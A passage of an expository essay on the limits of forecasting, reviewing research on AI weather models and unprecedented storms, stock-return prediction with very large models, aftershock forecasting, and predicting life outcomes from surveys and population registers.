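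The adjustments might have corrected errors in the measurements, or they might have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, the pair gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's improved by 62%, so much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the model instead. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit to past weather cannot show whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if those changes also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. GraphCast's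 forecasts stayed about as good because changes to GraphCast itself made up the difference.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz's argument implies, so the two-week limit may be too short. That is possible, but GraphCast is a poor test because it leaves out the small-scale motions that Lorenz's argument depends on. Even in GraphCast, the difference between forecasts from two nearly identical starting states eventually doubles about once a day. To match more than 14 days of weather, Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, to 64-bit ones. A superintelligence could probably extract more from existing observations than today's methods do, but no thermometer or satellite comes close to that precision.

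### Storms missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the record. They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For some versions, they left out every snapshot in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest category.

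| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms removed | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from one ocean basin | Much better than with all of them removed, but usually worse than with everything |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the fully trained model predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in this study. The model trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. Its forecasts gave no sign of the error, and average scores would not have revealed it either, because the model was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather.

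The model needed examples of strong tropical cyclones, which could come from another ocean. Removing a random quarter of the training data did no harm, so the amount of data did not cause the failure. The training data still contained deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but those draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

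Sun and colleagues also found that the simulated storms violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near their centres, even in the version that forecast the storms well. They conclude that the missing examples mattered more than the missing physics. But the same physical laws govern weak and strong cyclones. FourCastNet needed examples of strong storms only because of how it represented the data it had, and a mind that had learned those laws from weak storms would not have needed those examples.

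The same approach explains a successful forecast. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the highest value for that area in the AI models' training data. Five days earlier, GraphCast had forecast more than 50 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues capped the rainfall at 30 mm in records of similar storms elsewhere, then trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The original rainfall forecast had therefore depended on training data from heavier storms in other places.

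Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast's internal representation puts similar storms close together, wherever they occur. If so, a storm that was unprecedented in Dubai was a fairly ordinary case for GraphCast, because whether a case is out of distribution depends partly on how a learner represents it.

The team also found five storms outside the tropics that each dropped 90 mm or more in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for them, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is probably partly because training penalizes a forecast twice for putting heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain that never fell. Spreading the rain over a wider area is therefore safer. FuXi, a Chinese model, spreads rain out more than GraphCast. It forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so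 it could exceed the local record. A different training method might fix these low forecasts, but adding more storms to the training data would not necessarily do so.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in ordinary weather. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind on land broke the local record for that calendar month, in data going back to 1979. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately, so a single heatwave can account for many. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat the European Centre's physics-based model on weather in general, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the record-breaking cases at almost every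 forecast range. The AI forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The researchers conclude that the AI models have trouble extrapolating.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). If a day is equally likely to reach 36 °C or a record 42 °C, a model that minimises squared error should forecast 39 °C. On every day that reaches 42 °C, its forecast will be three degrees too low. A test that includes only record days will select those misses, even if the model is perfect.

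This explains why the AI forecasts fell short, but not fully why the physics-based model did better, because a single simulation drawn at random from the possible futures would fall short by just as much on average. The comparison also depends on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated it for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors on record temperatures when measured against ERA5, while the physics-based model had smaller errors when measured against the European Centre's operational analysis. For the strength of record winds, the physics-based model did better against both.

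A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison of ensembles for 2022, WeatherNext 2, a Google model, had a Brier score (lower is better) 24% below the physics-based ensemble's for record heat three days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score. WeatherNext 2 also beat the uncorrected physics-based ensemble when both were checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

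Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles generally did better than a physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but when heat records did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. For the most extreme cold, the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one when the events occurred.

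Even in this well-measured field, the recorded outcomes are uncertain. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The new results also don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a local record may have precedents elsewhere in the world. AI models do well when such precedents exist, but there is still little evidence that they can forecast a storm stronger than any of its kind in their training data.

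### Adding physics and better records

Better records have already improved forecasts of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of past cyclones as well as on global weather. It can forecast storm tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models can with the same accuracy. It also predicts storm strength better than specialised models that use far more detailed maps of the atmosphere. Large-scale weather patterns evidently contain more information about a storm's strength than forecasters had realised. This is good evidence that a better learner can find valid cues that experts have missed, at least where it has measured outcomes to learn from.

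Physics could help with storms that no database contains. Some hybrid models, such as NeuralGCM, solve physical equations for the large-scale flow and use neural networks for the rest. Zhang and colleagues consider hybrids promising because physical laws still hold beyond the historical record. Sun and colleagues are more cautious because hybrids do not by themselves add examples of rare events, and they want proof from tests like theirs. They prefer to simulate storms stronger than any on record with physics-based models and add the results to the training data. This requires equations that hold for storms nobody has observed.

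## Stock returns and aftershocks: very large models on little data

AI weather models learn from detailed global records that cover decades. Stock market forecasters have only one history to learn from, and most of each month's return is noise. Seismologists have long lists of small earthquakes but few large ones. For both stocks and earthquakes, researchers have tried models with thousands of adjustable parameters and compared them with rules simple enough to work out by hand.

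### Why an even split is hard to beat

In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and risk. The method requires the true average return of each asset, its variance, and its covariance with every other asset. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Investors don't know these numbers, so they estimate them from past returns. A crude alternative that requires no estimates is to put the same amount of money into every asset.

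In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal calculated how much data the optimised portfolio would need before it beat the even split. With values typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. They also tested 14 models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of real returns. None consistently beat the even split on measures such as the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

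The main difficulty is estimating average returns. Suppose a share returns 0.8% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years of data, the standard error of the estimated average is 5/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points, which is more than half of the average itself. After 3,000 months it is still 0.09 points. Optimising makes these errors more expensive because it moves money towards the assets that look best, which are often the ones that were lucky. The even split ignores real differences between assets, so it has some approximation error but no estimation error. Doubling the number of assets doubles the data required, much as the textbook rule for estimation error suggests.

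The even split does well partly because it is close to correct. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, show that if one common factor drives all the returns, and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, the even split approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. Its success therefore depends on how shares behave, and a simple rule that assumed something false about them would have lost. The even split was still hard to beat when Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

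The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses examples like this one to make a general case for simple rules. He separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Under uncertainty, he argues, a rule that ignores some information can predict better than one that uses all of it, especially when outcomes are hard to predict, there are many options and data are scarce. One of his examples is "take-the-best", a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses only the most reliable cue on which the two differ. Across 20 datasets, multiple regression fitted the known cases slightly better (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best did better on new ones (71% against 68%).

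Those gaps are small, and take-the-best still has to learn from data which cues are most reliable. Gigerenzer also co-authored a more moderate paper, *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that scientific progress sometimes requires complex models, and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

### Twelve thousand features, twelve months

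Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) make the boldest case for complexity, also using the US stock market, in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They tried to forecast the market's monthly return from 15 familiar predictors, including inflation, interest rates, the ratio of dividends to prices, and the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features". To make one feature, the computer multiplies each predictor by a random weight, adds up the results, and takes the sine or cosine of the total. The random weights stay fixed, and training sets only the coefficient on each feature, using the latest 12 months of data. The model then forecasts the next month, the window moves forward a month, and the process repeats.

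The training method is ridge regression. It chooses the coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

average squared error + *z* × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. A larger *z* makes the coefficients smaller, so the forecasts vary less from month to month.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports that its largest models achieve an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 when an investor uses their forecasts to decide how much to invest in the market. Holding the market earned a somewhat higher ratio over roughly the same period, but most of the model's return was separate from the market's, so an investor could in principle have gained by combining them. Returns also kept rising as the number of features grew. Kelly, who works at Yale and at the investment firm AQR, reasons that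 nobody knows the true formula for returns, so every small model is wrong, and a larger one can come closer to the truth. He advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features, but adds that this does not justify including arbitrary predictors.

In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, the same team of Kelly, Malamud and Zhou reported similar gains in foreign shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates, sometimes with fewer than 20 observations.

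### How a model can have more parameters than data

With 12 data points and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. A classical statistician would expect terrible forecasts from any of them. But when *z* is close to zero, ridge regression picks a specific set, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

The smallest possible case is a single month of training data in which the market returned 6%. Suppose the model has *P* features, all equal to 1 in that month. The coefficients must then add up to 6. If there is only one feature, its coefficient is 6. If there are 100, the smallest solution gives each a coefficient of 0.06. If the next month looks nothing like the first, and each feature is randomly +1 or −1, the forecast will typically be about 6 percentage points from zero with one feature, 0.6 with 100 and 0.06 with 10,000. But if the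 features all equal 1 again, every version of the model forecasts 6%. With many features, a past month affects the forecast strongly only when the present resembles it.

Error on new data peaks when the number of features is close to the number of data points. The model then has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly, and the only solution that does so often has huge coefficients. Adding more features beyond that point lowers the error again, a pattern known as double descent.

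Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, point out that the second descent happens even if there is nothing to learn. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of data points, and σ² the variance of the noise. For idealised features that carry no information about returns, and with almost no penalty, the error added by fitting is

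extra error = σ² / (γ − 1), for γ above 1

At γ = 1.1 the extra error is ten times the variance of the noise. At γ = 2 it equals the variance, and at γ = 1,000 it is about a thousandth of it. The model therefore appears to improve steadily with size, but only because its forecasts are settling down to a constant. This removes one of the more striking arguments for very large models on tiny datasets, though it doesn't cast doubt on the profits.

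### An average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the profits differently. When there are more features than data points, the forecast is always a weighted average of the returns in the training window (the weights need not add up to one). The weights depend on how closely each month's predictors resemble the current ones. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months comes very close to a simple formula:

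similarity ≈ exp(−2*d*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 predictors. The similarity is about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and 0.0003 at a distance of 2. So using 12,000 features gives roughly the same result as one line of arithmetic on the original 15 numbers.

Most of these predictors change slowly. Within a single year, last month is usually the month whose dividend-price ratio is closest to today's. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and forecasts that the market will keep doing what it has just done. Trading on that forecast is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, the distances between today's values and those of past months grow, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Both effects occur whether or not momentum has been profitable.

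Nagel tested the argument by altering the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets, but the 12,000-feature model kept giving recent returns the same positive weights and lost money. Nagel also compared it with a simple strategy that weights the past 12 returns from 12 down to 1 and divides by the recent variance of the predictors. The simple strategy had an information ratio (risk-adjusted performance beyond the market's) of 0.39, against 0.26 for the large model. After Nagel controlled for the simple strategy's returns, the large model's excess return fell by about two-thirds, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

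This is convincing evidence about the mechanism. The altered returns are a severe test because the model predicted the wrong direction, which is worse than failing to learn.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that such challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. Yang (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, sets out Kelly and Malamud's replies to several critics. Against Nagel, they say that the model should be expected to miss the new pattern if only the returns are changed and not the predictors. They regard the simple momentum rule as a distillation of the complex model, found afterwards. They also replaced the predictors with fake ones that moved just as slowly but were unrelated to returns, and the model lost its ability to forecast.

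That last result may be compatible with Nagel's, even though Nagel also scrambled the predictors and found nearly the same profits. Nagel's scrambling kept the dates on which the predictors had been volatile, and the fake predictors may not have. If so, the results could both hold because the predictors carry some information about when to bet less, and the model uses it without having learned from 12 months of returns that it is useful.

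In another version of the test, Guo and colleagues gave the model features from randomly chosen other periods and left the returns in place. The model with the real features earned a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of the scrambled ones. Their model also included an intercept, a constant that the penalty does not shrink. Kelly and Malamud had left it out because they thought it would lead the model to pick up momentum. With an intercept, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.86 to 1.00, depending on the penalty, with those of a strategy based on the plain average of the last 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found a correlation of 0.975 between heavily penalised forecasts and that average.

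The average happened to be a good guide before 1975 but not after. From then on, every version of the model that Guo and colleagues tried had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market. Kılıç (2025), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, found that the method brought only modest gains on exchange rates, and only in particular cases.

### What the features had already decided

"Effective degrees of freedom", which capture how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data, measure learning capacity better than the number of parameters does. Guo and colleagues set their model's penalty by testing candidates on the latest month. This procedure selected the heaviest available penalty in 48% of months. The model's median effective degrees of freedom were about 2.5, so despite its 12,000 coefficients it was typically about as flexible as a formula with two or three.

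That left the representation. The way the features were built determined which past months counted as similar before the model was trained on any returns, and 12 returns could do little to change that. Nagel notes that the same method would make sense with a very long record, where it could find months decades apart that resembled the present and average what followed. In a short record, the only similar month it can find is last month. A far more capable mind with the same 12 returns would have the same problem unless it got a better idea of which months are alike from somewhere else.

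More data per month might also help. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) describes models of individual US shares with up to 360,000 factors, trained on 360 months at a time. The largest had pricing errors 54.8% lower than a standard six-factor model's. This is better evidence for large models than the market forecasts are, but each month of data contains the returns of many companies, so the models had far more than 360 observations to learn from. Nagel accepts that comparing across companies may let a model learn from a shorter history. Even with this richer data, size may not be enough. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds that performance also depends on how a model selects among its many candidate components.

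Kelly and Malamud have meanwhile made a claim that bears directly on how much a superintelligence could gain. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that forecasters have confused two things, a market with little to predict and a market with a good deal to predict but too little data to learn it from. They measure success with *R*², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast accounts for. If *L* measures how far a model's forecasts respond to noise in its training data, then

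best possible *R*² ≥ (achieved *R*² + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

The reasoning is that a model that responds strongly to noise should forecast very badly, so if it forecasts only slightly badly, some real signal must be offsetting the noise. For example, if a model achieves an *R*² of zero and *L* is 0.25, the best possible *R*² is at least 0.2. Chen and colleagues estimate that monthly market returns are at least 20% predictable in principle, whereas the best existing models reach 1% or 2%.

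If that were right, most of the error above the true floor in today's market forecasts would be estimation error, and a mind with better priors could remove some of it. It would also be very surprising, because investors have long looked for such predictability. By a standard approximation, an investor who could predict 20% of the monthly variation would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of more than 1.7, over three times the market's. The calculation assumes that the unpredictable part of returns behaves the same way every month, but real markets are much more volatile in some years than in others. The method has some support from another series. It implied that at least 10% of the variation in unexpected changes in the Treasury bill rate was predictable, and a more flexible model then achieved 10%, but nobody has done the same for the stock market.

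### Aftershocks: 13,451 parameters against two

Earthquake patterns, unlike patterns in stock returns, don't disappear as investors trade on them. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (Nature, 2018), Phoebe DeVries, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into small cells and, for each cell, gave the network 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters in total.

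They scored it by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.849. Coulomb stress change, a physical measure that seismologists had used for decades, scored 0.583.

A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo replied in the same journal with *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. They fitted a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single unit, and got the same accuracy.

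| Method | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | None | 0.583 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.85 |

The network had less data than it first appears. Its more than 131,000 training examples came from fewer than 200 large earthquakes, and neighbouring cells around the same earthquake have a lot in common. Simple rules can also score well on this task. Aftershocks cluster near the fault that broke, so a rule that does little more than rank cells by their distance from the fault will put most of them in the right order.

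The network was still useful. DeVries and colleagues had themselves noticed that any one of three simple stress quantities, such as the largest change in shear stress, explained more than 98% of the variation in its predictions. Coulomb stress change had been the wrong summary, and the network helped to identify better ones. With a better summary, two parameters were enough. Helping to find such summaries may be the most useful thing a large model can do in a field with few cases, but someone still has to look for them after the model is trained.

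### Neural networks against the standard earthquake model

Predicting when earthquakes will happen is a harder task, and the simple rival there is much stronger. It is called ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, and treats every earthquake as capable of triggering others. In its basic form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

rate = μ + the sum, over all past earthquakes *i*, of *K* × exp[α(*m*ᵢ − *m*₀)] / (*t* − *t*ᵢ + *c*)^*p*

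Here μ is the background rate, *m*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are the magnitude and time of each past earthquake, and *m*₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. If *p* is 1 and *c* is tiny, an earthquake triggers a tenth as many aftershocks per day on day ten as on day one. If α is 2.3, an earthquake one unit larger triggers ten times as many. Seismologists have known about the decay with time since the 1890s, and the formula builds it in, leaving only five numbers to estimate from the data.

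Neural networks have beaten ETAS under some conditions. In *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023), Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues found that their network forecast the timing of Southern California earthquakes better than ETAS when trained on more than about 10,000 events. *A neural encoder for earthquake rate forecasting* (2023), by Oleg Zlydenko and colleagues, reports forecasts that gain over 4% more information per earthquake than ETAS and run a thousand times faster. Samuel Stockman, Daniel Lawson and Maximilian Werner (2023) found that ETAS and a neural network did about equally well when given only the larger events from the 2016 and 2017 earthquakes in central Italy. Adding much smaller events made ETAS worse but didn't harm the network's performance, probably because instruments miss many small earthquakes in the hours after a big one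 and these gaps affect the network less.

The same three researchers then built a stricter test, *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), because they thought machine-learning papers had been using a badly divided dataset and had not compared their models with a properly fitted ETAS. Their data cover California from 1971 to 2021. None of the three neural models they tested beat ETAS at forecasting when or where earthquakes happened. The earlier studies used different models, so this does not overturn their results, but it does suggest that some other results looked better than they should have because the comparison was weak.

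Better detection should favour the networks. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so more sensitive instruments can multiply the number of recorded events within a few years, but they add almost nothing to the number of large ones. A network trained on the new catalogues will forecast large earthquakes better only to the extent that they start and spread in the same way as small ones, and seismologists still disagree about whether they do.

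## Life outcomes and reoffending: more data about each person

Seismologists have to wait for more large earthquakes, but social scientists can also collect more data about each person. Some surveys follow the same families for decades, and a few countries link tax, school and hospital records for their whole populations. If experts judge people badly because they know too little about each person, such data should help a lot.

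### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of more than 4,200 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, and tested the children's abilities. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each child's life from birth to age nine, plus the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. For the other half, they had to predict the teenager's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the household had experienced material hardship, eviction, a layoff or job training.

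The organisers scored each forecast by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was about 10% smaller than if someone had predicted the average grade for every child (the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9). The other five outcomes were also hard to predict. The best models did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert chose.

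*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the organisers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes by trying to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. For the median outcome, the selected model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53), the teenager's height (0.62) and whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63).

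A regression with two variables matched the complex models on height, one of the few outcomes where they had seemed to do better. The complex models scored 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, the regression scored 0.62 too. Most of the predictable outcomes were probably predictable because, like height, they change slowly and interviewers had recorded something similar before.

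### What the survey missed

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), the plan for a later Dutch contest, lists several explanations researchers gave for the Challenge's results. Scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, the study may have had too few families for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many teenagers whose grades were much better or worse than the Challenge's best model had predicted. They divided the model's error into irreducible error and "learning error", which combines approximation and estimation error, and found three sources of irreducible error.

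Some teenagers' lives had changed after the last survey that the teams could use. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Another teenager, Charles, attended an online school, and for one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a four-point scale, while the forecast was 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

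In other cases, the important facts were already true by age nine, but the survey had not asked about them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04.

The survey had also measured some facts too crudely. At age nine, Hennessey told interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In fact, they fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police or threw her out of the house. The model predicted that her average would be 2.71, but it was 1.25.

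These stories are persuasive, but explaining a result is easier than predicting it. Some children keep their grades up after a parent dies, and many teenagers play video games. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the forecast, which reduces the risk of a forced explanation, but the families knew the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate how much of the total error came from each source. They also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts, because the important facts differed from family to family.

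Asking about everything would create a different problem, because a model would have too many weights to estimate from too few families. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and knew that no more than two of them interact at a time, the model would have 500,500 weights to estimate, one for each variable and one for each pair, from about 2,000 families. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has the expert knowledge to shorten the list much further. A superintelligence might have that knowledge, and could then remove some of the learning error. But it could not learn from a survey of nine-year-olds that Charles would later do his schoolwork in the basement.

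### Lives as sequences of events

Denmark's national registers offer far more cases and far finer detail. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used day-by-day records of jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. The researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" of codes and each life into a sequence of these sentences. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They first trained it on data from more than two million people to fill in missing codes and recognise whether events were in the right order. They then trained it to predict particular outcomes.

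One task was to predict which adults aged up to 55 would die in the next four years. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% higher than the other methods the team tried. It also predicted people's answers to four personality questions better than an older type of neural network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them.

The model's internal representation is more impressive than these scores. The researchers gave it 100 income levels as arbitrary codes, without indicating which were higher, and it arranged them all in the correct order. It also placed the code for heart implants close to the codes for heart disease, although they are in different chapters of the official classification. A model trained on millions of lives can evidently learn a good deal about how the world is organised without being told.

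Early deaths were still hard to predict. The researchers looked at five people who had died although life2vec had predicted they would probably survive. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. A person's history of jobs and hospital visits may contain no sign of such a death, however well a model represents that history.

Most long-running surveys have far too few participants to train a transformer from scratch. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) instead started with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. They wrote out the lives of about 65,000 participants in a German survey as lists of events in ordinary words, and trained the model further on these lists. They then gave it part of a person's list and asked it to predict what happened next and at what age.

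| Method | Correct event | Correct event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Transformer trained from nothing | 50.4% | 8.8% |

LifeSentence was the best at predicting the next event, and the transformer trained only on the survey was the worst. This is good evidence that knowledge from other sources can make up for a shortage of cases. For example, a model trained on text about apprenticeships does not need survey data to learn that they tend to end in a vocational certificate.

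LifeSentence's advantage was much larger in predicting when events would happen than which ones would. This may be partly because many events, such as leaving school or finishing military service, follow a timetable. The task was also easier than real forecasting in one respect. The survey was already known to have recorded another event, so the model did not have to predict whether someone would have a child or lose a job within a fixed period.

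### Asking people or reading their records

In the Dutch contest, known as PreFer, 147 researchers worked on a question of that kind. They tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants first used a survey that covered subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. Some were then given access to government registers covering the whole population, which mostly went back to the mid-1990s.

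The organisers used the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of actual new parents whom the model identified, and precision is the share of predicted new parents who had a child.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Best model's recall | 66% | 64% |
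| Best model's precision | 91% | 55% |
| Best model's F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a simple demographic formula | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey models did better with roughly four thousand times fewer people. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. When the organisers corrected for this, the survey score fell to 0.63, too close to the register score of 0.59 to be clearly better. But they also linked the survey to the registers and tested both models on the same people, and the survey model's squared error was 0.03 lower.

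The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A formula that used only the answer had an F1 of 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models failed to beat it. The scores of two of the models fell substantially when the organisers removed the question. People who say they want a child soon have already weighed up their relationship, health, finances and much else that no register contains. A superintelligence with only the registers would have to try to infer all this from tax records.

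Data on more people would not have helped much. The best register model improved very little after its first 100,000 training cases, and the survey model improved only slightly after about 1,000. Richer representations of each person's data did not help either. The teams with register data tried a transformer based on life2vec and a language model that read each person's records as text, a method that Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call *The Book of Life approach*. Both had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the score of the winning set of decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

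Combining different kinds of facts improved the predictions. When the organisers gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. They had to use a smaller training set for this comparison.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological luck. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, but some took longer to conceive than others, and some pregnancies failed. A few couples who did not want a child had one because their contraception failed. A model given each person's exact age, partnership and intentions reached the scores in the last row of the table. The range depends mainly on whether contraceptive failure accounts for 1% or 17% of births.

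The best survey model scores well below this ceiling, so a better judge seems possible. The room for improvement is probably smaller than the gap suggests, because the simulated couples never separated, changed their minds or postponed trying. But the simulation also treated how long each couple took to conceive as luck, and genetic or medical data might predict which couples would take longest. A superintelligence might therefore achieve more by choosing what to measure than by reanalysing the existing records.

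### Clinicians, formulas and untrained strangers

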